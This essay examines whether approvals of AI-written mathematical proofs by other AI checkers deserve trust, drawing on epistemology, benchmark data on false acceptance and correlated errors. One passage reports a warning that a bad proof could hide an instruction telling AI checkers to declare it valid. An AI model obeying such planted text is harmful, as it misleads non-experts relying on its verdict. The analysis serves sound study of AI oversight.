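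Gowers also describes misunderstanding Sébastien Bubeck when he first heard the news on a video call. He thought the model had proved the conjecture, and learned from an email the next morning that the model had disproved it. Even a Fields medallist can mistake a result for its opposite in conversation, so it helps to get the exact claim in writing before asking who endorses it.

The checkers' interests also matter. OpenAI itself approached at least one of them, and Quanta Magazine reports that Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving academia to work there. It would be unfair to infer that this affected what he wrote in May, and the result doesn't depend on his word, since any number theorist can read the published proof.

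*Beyond the Library* (2026) later described a Lean version of the main theorem and its supporting argument. This version assumes two older theorems, whose statements the authors compared with the original sources by hand. A separate formalisation, by a system called Aleph Prover, relies on the same two theorems. A non-expert who accepts the unit distance result no longer has to trust the model or its developer, only that several named specialists read a short proof carefully. The Lean versions make it less likely that the specialists all overlooked something.

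### Why most proofs won't get such readers

The unit distance proof was unusually attractive to check. The problem was famous, and the nine authors could fit the whole argument into a few pages for readers with about a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Wang writes in the companion paper that this made verification relatively smooth, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

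Wood points out that the result doesn't show the times AI systems have claimed to have a proof and been wrong. Someone has to read those proofs too, at least far enough to find the mistake. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for an AI system to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she doesn't think mathematicians are prepared enough for this.

Proofs are also getting cheap to produce. Quanta Magazine quotes a Google DeepMind team as putting its agent's cost at a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. In May, Physics World reported that too few people had the skills to check the proofs that AI systems were producing at scale. OpenAI's October release came in 372 families of related results. If each family had nine readers, as the unit distance proof did, that would require 3,348 assignments, each for someone who knows the right branch of mathematics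 and has the time. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that nobody should flood researchers with unverified proofs and expect them to do the "unpaid labour" of checking.

Fewer of the mathematicians best able to judge a proof may be available in future. Terence Tao used to discuss proofs with amateurs on Bloom's site, but he has stepped away from that community to focus on getting work done, according to Quanta Magazine.

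Even before AI systems wrote proofs, experts could not always verify a proof by reading it. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole, and Hales set out to have a computer check it. The Indian Express reports that the computer check took about 20 work-years. Hales was an established mathematician with a solution to a famous problem. Someone with 150 pages from a chatbot about an obscure problem will struggle to find even one referee.

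## Why a second AI checker moves the trust problem

Someone who can't find a referee can ask a second AI system to check the proof. It will read 150 pages in minutes and return a clear verdict. The argument below is that its approval, even if a third and fourth system agree, can't by itself settle whether the proof is correct.

1. The non-expert can't judge whether the proof is correct.
2. So if the non-expert believes it after a check, the belief rests on the checker's verdict.
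3. The verdict supports the belief only if the non-expert has reason to think that the checker is reliable on proofs like this one.
4. The non-expert can't get that reason by inspecting the checker's verdicts, because knowing whether a verdict is right takes the same ability as judging the proof.
5. Another AI checker would provide another verdict of the same sort and leave the non-expert in the same position.
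6. Therefore, adding AI checkers never by itself supplies the missing reason.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a regress, because each answer raises the original question again. After ten approvals, the person has one proof and ten verdicts, and can't assess any of them. The proof may be correct and the checkers may be excellent, but the person can't tell that from the verdicts alone.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, except when the checker rejects a proof for a reason the person can test with arithmetic. The regress is therefore a bigger problem for approvals than for rejections. Premise 2 could fail if the person had other reasons to believe the theorem, such as knowing that specialists expected it to be true. But the person had those reasons before the check, and the question is what the verdict adds to them. The other three premises face more serious objections.

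### Whether a reason is needed at all

People accept most of what they hear without first investigating the speaker. The philosopher Tyler Burge defended this habit in *Content Preservation* (1993). *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) sets out Burge's Acceptance Principle, which gives everyone a general right to accept what a source presents as true unless there is reason to doubt it. Burge calls this sort of right an entitlement, and it doesn't require a separate argument that the source is reliable. If the principle covers AI checkers, premise 3 is false and the regress doesn't start.

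Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* (2006) that Burge bases the entitlement on a conceptual connection between apparent rationality and truth. An AI checker's verdict appears to come from a rational source. Burge also argued in 1998 that people can be entitled to accept the output of a computer proof.

But the entitlement ends once there is reason for doubt. In one of Malmgren's examples, professor X tells her a complex theorem he has just proved, and professor Y tells her that X is highly unreliable. She can no longer just take X's word for it. If she later catches Y spreading lies about X, she can believe the theorem again, but her belief now depends partly on what she has learned about Y.

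Published tests can give similar reasons to doubt AI systems. BrokenArXiv measured proving, not checking, but anyone who knows how often GPT-5.4 "proved" the test's false statements has reason to question an approval from a similar model. A newer model may deserve more trust, but showing this takes evidence about that model, which premise 3 requires.

Burge's view also depends on facts the non-expert doesn't have. According to Graham, the entitlement rests on competences that are reliable in normal conditions. Malmgren adds that a listener can inherit a warrant only if the speaker already has it. So a person who cites Burge to defend trusting an AI checker is assuming that the checker is reliable and has good grounds for its verdict.

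Burge once claimed that people can sometimes learn things from others a priori, meaning that sense experience adds nothing to their warrant. By 2011, he had come to think that such warrant is always empirical. Graham notes that the Acceptance Principle doesn't entail the claims Burge gave up, so Burge's change of mind doesn't rescue premise 3.

Reliabilism offers a different reason to reject premise 3. It holds that a belief is warranted if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. One motive for such theories, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, is that young children and animals seem to know things about the world without reflecting on their reasons.

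Suppose Anna's checker approves 1% of wrong proofs and Ben's approves 50%. Each submits a correct proof and gets the same message of approval. A reliabilist can say that Anna knows her theorem is true and Ben doesn't. But neither can tell which checker is more reliable, so reliabilism doesn't help them choose a checker or decide whether to rely on their theorems. Premise 3 may therefore be too strong as a claim about knowledge. It is much more plausible as a claim about what a person can responsibly rely on, which is all the regress argument requires.

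### How a checker can seem to confirm itself

Premise 4 is true, but a non-expert can look beyond the verdicts to the checker's track record on proofs already known to be correct or incorrect. A good record can give them a reason to trust the checker. Someone who knows nothing about electronics can test a metal detector in a similar way, by burying ten coins and ten wooden buttons.

The person then also has to trust whoever set and marked the test, such as the medallist and the language model behind BrokenMath. But they include people who can judge the mathematics, and outsiders can examine their work.

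A non-expert can't measure a checker's accuracy by having it mark its own answers. Suppose the non-expert has 100 proofs, 40 correct and 60 wrong, but doesn't know which are which. The checker approves all the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 50%. To test it, the person asks the same checker to go through the proofs again and identify the correct ones. If it repeats its answers, it will seem to have been right on all 100. It would have got the same score if it had approved every wrong proof, or none of them.

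In a fresh chat, the checker might reverse its verdict on six of the 100 proofs and score 94%. This looks more like a real test result, but it measures only consistency, and a checker can make the same mistakes every time.

Jonathan Vogel described this mistake in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) with the example of Roxanne, a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

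Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. If each reading gives Roxanne knowledge about her tank, it is hard to explain why she can't combine the readings to learn that her gauge works. Anyone who uses reliabilism or Burge's principle to reject premise 3 has to block that inference.

In a 1986 paper, William Alston called the underlying fault epistemic circularity. None of Roxanne's premises states that the gauge is reliable, so her argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, but she has to rely on the gauge to accept them. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the source was reliable. But it can't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because a fortune-teller could use a crystal ball to confirm the ball's own predictions.

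Alston was mainly concerned with basic sources such as sense perception, which people can't test without using their senses. AI checkers are easier to test because specialists can judge proofs without them. A non-expert therefore has no good reason to settle for a circular test, though it is easy to use one by accident. For example, they might ask a checker to rate its confidence in its own verdict, or test checker A against checker B after choosing B because its verdicts usually matched A's.

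### Checkers of another kind

Premise 5 assumes that the next checker will be no better placed than the last. One objection is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117 takes a long time by hand, but confirming that 1009 × 1013 equals 1,022,117 takes about a minute. A system could therefore be better at checking proofs than at producing them, and even a fresh instance of the prover might catch some of the prover's mistakes.

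But multiplication has a fixed procedure, whereas checking a proof in ordinary prose means working out the reasons the author left unstated. The students in Selden and Selden's study had trouble doing this with arguments of a few lines. How much easier checking is for a particular AI system has to be measured, and a non-expert can't learn it from the system's approvals.

The next checker might also work in a completely different way. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for anyone to read. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the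 code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

According to the article, using one computer to check another is less circular than it sounds, because Claude is statistical while Lean's checker applies fixed rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. These reasons for trusting the kernel don't depend on the opinion of Claude or another model. A kernel can therefore be a better place to stop adding checkers, and Premise 5 is plausible only when the new checker is another language model that the person knows no more about than the first.

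### An earlier dispute about trusting computers

Philosophers had a similar argument nearly fifty years earlier about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. The machine ran for more than 1,000 hours, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

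The proof assumes that some map needs five colours and considers the smallest such map. It lists configurations, or patterns of regions, and shows that this map must contain at least one of them. It then shows that a map containing any of them can't be the smallest, which contradicts the assumption. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) reports that a computer program had to check 1,834 configurations.

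Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Traditional proofs convince people, can in principle be turned into formal proofs, and are surveyable, meaning that a person can check them from start to finish. The computer proof met the first two conditions, but nobody could check all its calculations in a lifetime. He wrote that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of the theorem. Mathematicians accepted it because they trusted the computer, and they trusted the computer because of empirical evidence about machines and programs. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment and that the theorem was the first known only through experience.

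Secco and Pereira describe several replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it, and that a complicated proof isn't a different kind of proof just because another person can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long calculations by hand also depend on the empirical assumption that someone carried them out correctly, so the computer's role was nothing new. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem proved with a computer is known only through experience, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

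Wong draws on Burge to argue that people can gain a priori knowledge through computers or testimony, because experience can put someone in a position to know a theorem without being part of the justification for it. Prawitz points out that whether a belief counts as a priori has little bearing on how likely it is to be true, which is more useful to a non-expert deciding what to believe.

Appel recalled that an early audience for the proof split by age. People over 40 couldn't believe that a computer proof was correct. Those under 40 had less confidence in the part that people could read, because they couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

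Appel defended the proof by saying that worried readers could write a similar program and run the calculations themselves. In the 1980s, a student named Ulrich Schmidt checked details of the proof independently and found an error. Appel and Haken replied that it didn't affect the result, and published a routine for correcting errors. According to Cook, a formal version existed in the proof assistant Coq by 2005. He writes that everyone is now satisfied that the theorem is true, although nobody has found a proof that lets a reader see why.

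Successive checks of the four-colour theorem reduced how much people had to trust the original program, but a series of approvals from similar language models wouldn't necessarily do the same. Appel and Haken also understood the procedure their program followed for each configuration, but nobody can yet give a comparable account of how a language model reaches its verdict on a long proof.

### The case against proofs by language models

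In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025), Tanswell and Berg revive Tymoczko's concern in a stronger form. They argue that a proof written by a language model can't give people proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes, and that neither human nor computer checking fully solves the problem.

Tanswell and Berg accept that people can have excellent reasons to believe a theorem without this special kind of justification. One of their examples is the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers to check whether a large number is prime. A number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a trillion. That may be smaller than the chance of an error in an ordinary published proof, yet mathematicians don't count passing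 the test as a proof. They conclude that reliability alone doesn't give mathematical justification.

Their main argument comes from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Kripke imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answers as "plus" for every sum that anyone has worked out so far, but different answers beyond some point. Past examples can't show whether someone has been using plus or quus. Language models also learn from a finite number of examples, so however often a model has added correctly, it might still go wrong in a new situation. Tanswell and Berg imagine one that has learned that 2 + 2 = 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it makes 5.

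People also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg argue that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows people rarely learn deviant concepts and can easily correct them when they do. They think language models are more like an alien intelligence and already behave in strange and arbitrary ways.

This answer weakens Tanswell and Berg's claim that reliability could never be enough. If the problem is the mere possibility of a deviant rule, it affects human mathematicians too. If the problem is that models have gone wrong in practice, evidence could show that newer models rarely do. Tanswell and Berg themselves reject arguments from the unreliability of current models because future models could make them obsolete. Much of the evidence they cite comes from GPT-4 and earlier systems, so future models could make their reply to the human comparison obsolete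 too.

But shared biology and culture do give people a reason to expect other people to handle new cases as they would. We have less reason to expect this of a language model, so its success on familiar problems is weaker evidence that it can check an unusual research proof. This supports the requirement in premise 3 that a checker be reliable on proofs like the one in question.

The argument is also stronger against AI checkers than against AI provers. A reader or a kernel can find a prover's mistake, such as 2 + 2 = 5, in the proof itself. If a checker with a deviant standard writes only that a proof is correct, nothing in the verdict reveals the mistake.

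Tanswell and Berg doubt that people can check proofs well enough to solve the problem. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for a setup where a machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. Mathematicians have learned to look for the mistakes that other mathematicians make, but a language model can go wrong anywhere, even in a routine sentence. As models improve, errors become rarer, which makes it harder for people to stay alert.

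When errors become rarer, fewer wrong proofs can get through even if readers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 20 proofs in 100 are wrong and a reader catches 80% of them, so four get through. If a better model gets only two in 100 wrong, a bored reader who catches just 30% of those will let through 1.4 on average, even though the reader's false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 70%. Readers can also take an active role, as the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof did by rebuilding it.

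Tanswell and Berg argue that computer checking is also insufficient because a language model usually has to translate the proof into a formal language first. The proof assistant may reject the translation because of a translation error, or accept it because the model added an assumption or proved a different theorem. They are right that acceptance doesn't show that the original prose was correct. But as with Problem 1196, the formal proof can still establish the theorem, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended claim and the proof uses no unwanted assumptions.

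Tanswell and Berg also warn about deliberate deception. Someone who writes a bad proof could hide an instruction in the text telling an AI system to declare it valid. A non-expert who gives such a proof to several chatbots might get several approvals that all result from the same hidden instruction.

Even if Tanswell and Berg are right about mathematical justification, a non-expert doesn't get it from a human proof either. Someone who can't follow Appel and Haken's argument, or Euclid's, believes the theorem on other people's word. Tanswell and Berg also value proofs for the understanding they provide, and *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. These are good reasons for mathematicians to want more than a formally correct proof. But someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true has to ask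 which source has the best evidence behind it.

### When delegation helps

Before any check, the non-expert has to trust that the prover made no mistake, and after the checker approves the proof, they have to trust that the prover made no mistake the checker would miss. Using a checker helps when the non-expert has better grounds for the second assumption than for the first. This requires reason to think that the checker is more likely to approve a correct proof than a wrong one.

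A fresh instance of the prover may meet this condition, but its approval alone doesn't show that it does. The person has better grounds for trust if the checker is a different model and outsiders have measured how it performs on similar proofs and found that it rarely accepts incorrect ones. Approval from a specialist who has worked through the argument is usually stronger evidence still. With a proof assistant, the person mostly has to trust a small program that many people have tested, but someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

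Delegation can also leave a person worse off. If a number theorist doubts a step but three chatbots approve the proof, a non-expert who sides with the majority trades a well-supported opinion for three whose reliability may never have been measured.

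## What approval by one or several AI checkers is worth

Researchers can measure how reliable an AI checker is by giving it proofs that experts have already judged. For a non-expert, the most important result is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs that the checker approves. Many studies instead report overall accuracy, which can hide a high false acceptance rate. If 90 proofs in a test of 100 are correct, a checker that approves all 100 is 90% accurate even though it approved all 10 wrong proofs.

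### How closely AI checkers agree with experts

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) compares grades from experts and 14 language models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All the solutions contain known errors, and the experts graded each one from 0 to 7. The main measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of grades are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

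Two experts grading separately had an agreement score of 0.76. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, no model reached 0.70, which the paper treats as a minimum for automated scoring. With only the problem and the solution, the best model scored 0.53. The 0.53 figure is the relevant one for someone with an AI-generated proof of an open problem, because no reference solution exists. A new grading method in the same paper raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but it also needs a reference solution.

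Several models graded too high. Given the reference solution, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave about 1.4 points out of 7 too many on average and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. The study doesn't provide a false acceptance rate, because these grades don't translate directly into approvals and rejections.

*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland et al., 2026), which appeared in August, reports a more favourable result. It tests AI models on proving 300 theorems from published computer science papers and marks their proofs automatically. The grader collects four verdicts on each proof from Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, and accepts the proof if at least three are favourable. It was more than 90% accurate on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs labelled by experts. That is fewer than ten mistakes in total, so it approved fewer than ten of the 50 incorrect proofs.

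But the grader had access to the published proof each time. The researchers also seem to have tuned its instructions on the same 100 proofs, despite calling the set "held-out", and this would inflate the measured accuracy. They tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Pro, only as provers, so the study gives no false acceptance rate for either.

### How often they approve wrong proofs

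*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured false acceptance directly. Five AI models wrote proofs for 272 problems at the level of late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Then 48 human evaluators, all with doctoral-level training, spent more than 1,000 hours scoring over 1,300 proofs from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. Seven AI models, including some that had written proofs, also judged the proofs.

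| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share of expert-failed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out, so its overall pass rate was nearly the same as the experts' even though they did not agree closely on individual proofs.

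Some of the failed proofs scored 0.75, which typically meant a sound structure with a subtle gap. Such gaps are harder to spot than a nonsensical step, so a checker might do better on a set of proofs that also included cruder errors. But Gonzalez and colleagues describe many of these gaps as fatal, and a proof with a fatal gap doesn't establish its theorem. Stricter written instructions didn't bring GPT-5.2 Pro's scores any closer to the experts'.

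In a November 2025 experiment on harder problems, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*) asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs, 24 each for problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USAMO. A weaker model, GPT-OSS, had written the proofs, and every one contained a critical error. GPT-5 approved seven, a false acceptance rate of 14.6%. It correctly rejected the other 41, which makes its accuracy 85.4%, although the paper prints 87.2%.

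Leading models score above 90% on ProofBench, a standard test of proof grading, so a non-expert who had looked up GPT-5's score might have expected fewer false approvals. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither giving GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking the majority of five judgements solved the problem. They recommend human verification where the stakes are high, especially on hard problems that models seldom solve.

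The 14.6% figure is rough. It comes from 48 proofs of only two problems, which are not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would leave a plausible range of 7% to 27%. The instructions can matter as much as the model. In another test, Mahdavi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3, the same competition proofs with three sets of instructions. Under general-purpose instructions, only 18% of the proofs it approved were correct. One set written for checking proofs raised this to 23% and another to 58%, although with the last set the model rejected about 13% of the correct proofs.

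Human graders also make mistakes, with an estimated accuracy of 90.4% on a large collection called the Open Proof Corpus, compared with 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mahdavi and colleagues show that a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and one formatting mark was right 65% of the time on the same collection, ahead of GPT-4.1. The rule worked because AI models often get geometry wrong. Some of these percentages may therefore mean little, since a checker can score well on such a test by picking up patterns unrelated to whether a proof is valid.

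Some published success rates are calculated from AI checkers' verdicts. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark textbook proofs by four models, including itself. It ranked first with 66.4%. People were to review a fifth of the verdicts, and the researchers would accept the whole batch if the reviewers disagreed with no more than 20% of those they checked. A procedure that tolerates one wrong verdict in five can't establish the model's score to a tenth of a percentage point, though the model may well have deserved first place.

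*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) ran a model in three passes over 200 randomly chosen conjectures and obtained 125 proposed proofs and counterexamples. A new instance of the same model approved between 80% and 85% of those from the first two passes and all of those from the third. The third batch may have been flawless, or the checker may have missed errors in it. Nobody can tell which from the approval rate without also knowing which attempts were correct.

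### What one approval is worth

The chance that an approved proof is correct depends partly on the base rate, the share of submitted proofs that were correct to begin with. A false acceptance rate of 14.6% therefore doesn't imply that an approved proof has an 85.4% chance of being correct.

Suppose a checker with GPT-5's false acceptance rate of 7/48 reviews 1,000 proofs, of which 5% are correct. Suppose also that it approves 90% of the correct proofs. The 90% figure is an assumption, because the 48 proofs in the experiment were all incorrect. The checker then approves 45 of the 50 correct proofs and about 139 of the 950 incorrect ones, so only about 25% of the 184 approved proofs are correct.

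If half of the 1,000 proofs are correct, the same checker approves 450 correct proofs and about 73 wrong ones. An approved proof is now correct about 86% of the time, but the user sees the same message in both cases.

The table gives the chance that an approved proof is correct for other false acceptance rates, still assuming that the checker approves 90% of correct proofs.

| False acceptance rate | If 5% of submitted proofs are correct | If 50% are correct |
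|---|---|---|
| 38% (GPT-5.2 Pro on university problems) | 11% | 70% |
| 14.6% (GPT-5 on two olympiad problems) | 25% | 86% |
| 5% (hypothetical) | 49% | 95% |
| 1% (hypothetical) | 83% | 99% |

Both olympiad and university problems have known solutions, and nobody has measured these rates on AI-generated proofs of open problems. Newer checkers may be considerably better. But if only one proof in 20 is correct, even a checker that accepts just 1% of wrong proofs would leave about one in six of its approved proofs wrong.

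The base rate is hard to know for a particular problem. GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68% of the theorems in *TCS-BENCH*, according to the AI grader, but those were published results, and the model received the definitions and many of the lemmas it needed. A problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades presumably belongs much nearer the 5% column, or below 5%. An approval therefore deserves the least confidence on a famous problem, even though it would impress people most there.

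### Trying again until something passes

When the checker rejects a proof, people usually ask the prover for another, which takes a minute. Suppose the prover can't solve the problem, so every proof it writes is wrong, and each new proof has an independent 7/48 chance of approval. The chance that the checker rejects ten in a row is (41/48)¹⁰, or about 21%, so a user who tries up to ten times has about a 79% chance of getting a wrong proof approved.

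This makes the eventual approval worth much less. Suppose that 1,000 people each bring one problem, and that the prover always solves 50 of them and never the other 950. If everyone submits one proof, about 25% of the approved proofs are correct, as before. If everyone may submit up to ten proofs and stops at the first approval, nearly all of the 50 people with solvable problems get a correct proof approved, but about 754 of the other 950 get a wrong proof approved. Only about 6% of the approved proofs are then correct, barely above the 5% of problems that the prover can solve.

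The drop depends on the assumption that some problems are out of the prover's reach. If every new attempt at every problem had the same 5% chance of being right, the first approved proof would still be correct 25% of the time, however many attempts came before it. Real cases lie between these two assumptions. A difficult open problem is probably closer to the pessimistic one, because a model that lacks the key idea is likely to lack it on later attempts too.

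The attempts may not be separate either. Many users paste the checker's objections back to the prover and ask it to fix them. This can repair a proof, but it removes only the errors the checker notices, so the checker's final approval is weak evidence that none remain.

This loop produces premature certificates, often without any dishonesty. The checker accepts the proof in its last message, and the user posts it without mentioning the nine rejections, which may have seemed like ordinary steps towards a finished proof. Price's habit of rechecking solutions in fresh chats carries the same risk when no expert reads the result afterwards.

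A user can limit the effect of repeated attempts by deciding in advance how many to make and reporting all the verdicts. It also helps to consult a different checker only once, on the final version, so that at least its approval doesn't come from repeated attempts.

### When a second approval adds evidence

How much that other checker adds depends on whether its errors are independent. The errors of checkers A and B on wrong proofs are independent if A's approval of a wrong proof makes B no more likely to approve it. In symbols:

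P(A and B approve, given that the proof is wrong) = P(A approves, given that it is wrong) × P(B approves, given that it is wrong)

In the same example of 1,000 proofs, 50 are correct. Suppose that A and B each have a false acceptance rate of 7/48, and that 81% of the correct proofs (90% of 90%), or about 40, get both approvals. If the checkers' errors on wrong proofs are independent, B also approves 7/48 of the 139 wrong proofs that A approved, or about 20. A proof with two approvals is then correct about 67% of the time, up from 25% with one.

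Now suppose that B tends to miss what A misses and approves 60% of the wrong proofs that A approved. About 83 wrong proofs then get two approvals, and only about 33% of the proofs with two approvals are correct. B's false acceptance rate over all the wrong proofs can still be 7/48, so testing B alone wouldn't reveal that it tends to miss the same errors as A. In Goldman's terms, B's approval multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 6.2 if the checkers' errors are independent, but only by 1.5 if they overlap this much.

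Assuming that checkers make errors independently becomes more dangerous as the number of approvals grows. Under that assumption, five approvals would raise the chance that a proof is correct from 5% to 99.8%. Someone with subscriptions to five chatbots could collect those approvals in an afternoon, but the 99.8% figure would be far too high if all five tended to miss the same errors.

### How often checkers share errors

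Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. To make critical software safer, they sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote of the outputs, on the theory that different teams will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested that theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone.

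AI models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping text by similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models that had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. (This 60% is not the one in the calculation above, which concerned how often B errs at all when A has erred.)

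A model judging another model's answer will also accept a mistake it would make itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

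More recent studies suggest that the problem has not gone away. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence predicts fewer than one. The paper estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If r is 0, nine judges are worth nine. Here r was 0.391, so they were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same average correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth no more than about 2.6.

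Using AI checkers from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well AI judges picked the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a freely downloadable one was only 0.07, but the downloadable models made more mistakes, and mixing the two groups didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

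A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but somebody who didn't know the law couldn't have told which one.

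None of these five studies used mathematical proofs, so their correlations may not hold for proof checking. There is less evidence on proofs, and it is more mixed. The majority vote that failed to stop GPT-5's false approvals came from asking one model five times, which is the method least likely to produce independent errors. Mahdavi and colleagues also averaged the scores of different models when choosing the best of several proofs, and this generally did no better than the best single judge.

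Paparas and colleagues found a clearer benefit in using a different model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated judgements were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so asking it again rarely produced a different answer. Gemini models were much better at judging each other's proofs. Given one correct and one wrong proof, the critic rated the correct one higher about 85% to 90% of the time. However, both models came from Google, and "correct" seems to mean that the AI grader had accepted the proof, so the results would not reveal an error shared by the critic and the grader.

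Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for judges to favour proofs from their own model family after allowing for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the judge. Two impartial judges can still overlook the same gap, however. A non-expert should prefer a different model to a fresh instance of the prover, and a model from another company may be better still. Neither choice justifies multiplying the checkers' false acceptance rates.

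### What AI checkers are good for

When few of the proofs are correct, approvals are less reliable and rejections are more reliable. In the example with 1,000 proofs and 5% correct, the checker rejects about 811 wrong proofs and only five correct ones, so more than 99% of rejected proofs are wrong. When half of the proofs are correct, about 90% of rejected proofs are wrong.

This makes AI checkers useful for sorting. A specialist who read only the 184 approved proofs would find that about one in four was correct, compared with one in 20 among all 1,000, and would miss just five correct proofs. That would save a great deal of work for a site such as Bloom's, which receives more AI-generated proofs than people can read, even though most of the approved proofs would be wrong.

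AI checkers can also improve results by helping to choose between candidate proofs. In Google's test, the same proving system solved 162 of the 300 problems with one model and 165 with another. Together, the two runs solved 217 different problems. Paparas and colleagues used one model's criticisms of the other's proof to decide which of the two to submit, and the submitted proofs solved 213 problems, again by the AI grader's count. The critic had no access to the published proofs, so this method can help a user who has two candidate proofs and no way to choose between them.

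When Koren paired Claude Opus 4.8 with a second model, GPT-5.5, the pair caught three of its own false claims. Koren thinks a single confident pass would have missed one of them, a result about a balanced budget. He sorted through the objections himself and also ran numerical simulations. Still, catching the three errors was valuable, even though the pair may have missed others.

A non-expert can test some objections with arithmetic, as with the flawed proof about primes, but an approval rarely contains anything to test. More technical objections can go to someone who knows the field. A mathematician who won't read 150 pages from a stranger may be willing to say whether a certain lemma requires a finite graph. Answering may take five minutes, and the mathematician has no stake in the proof.

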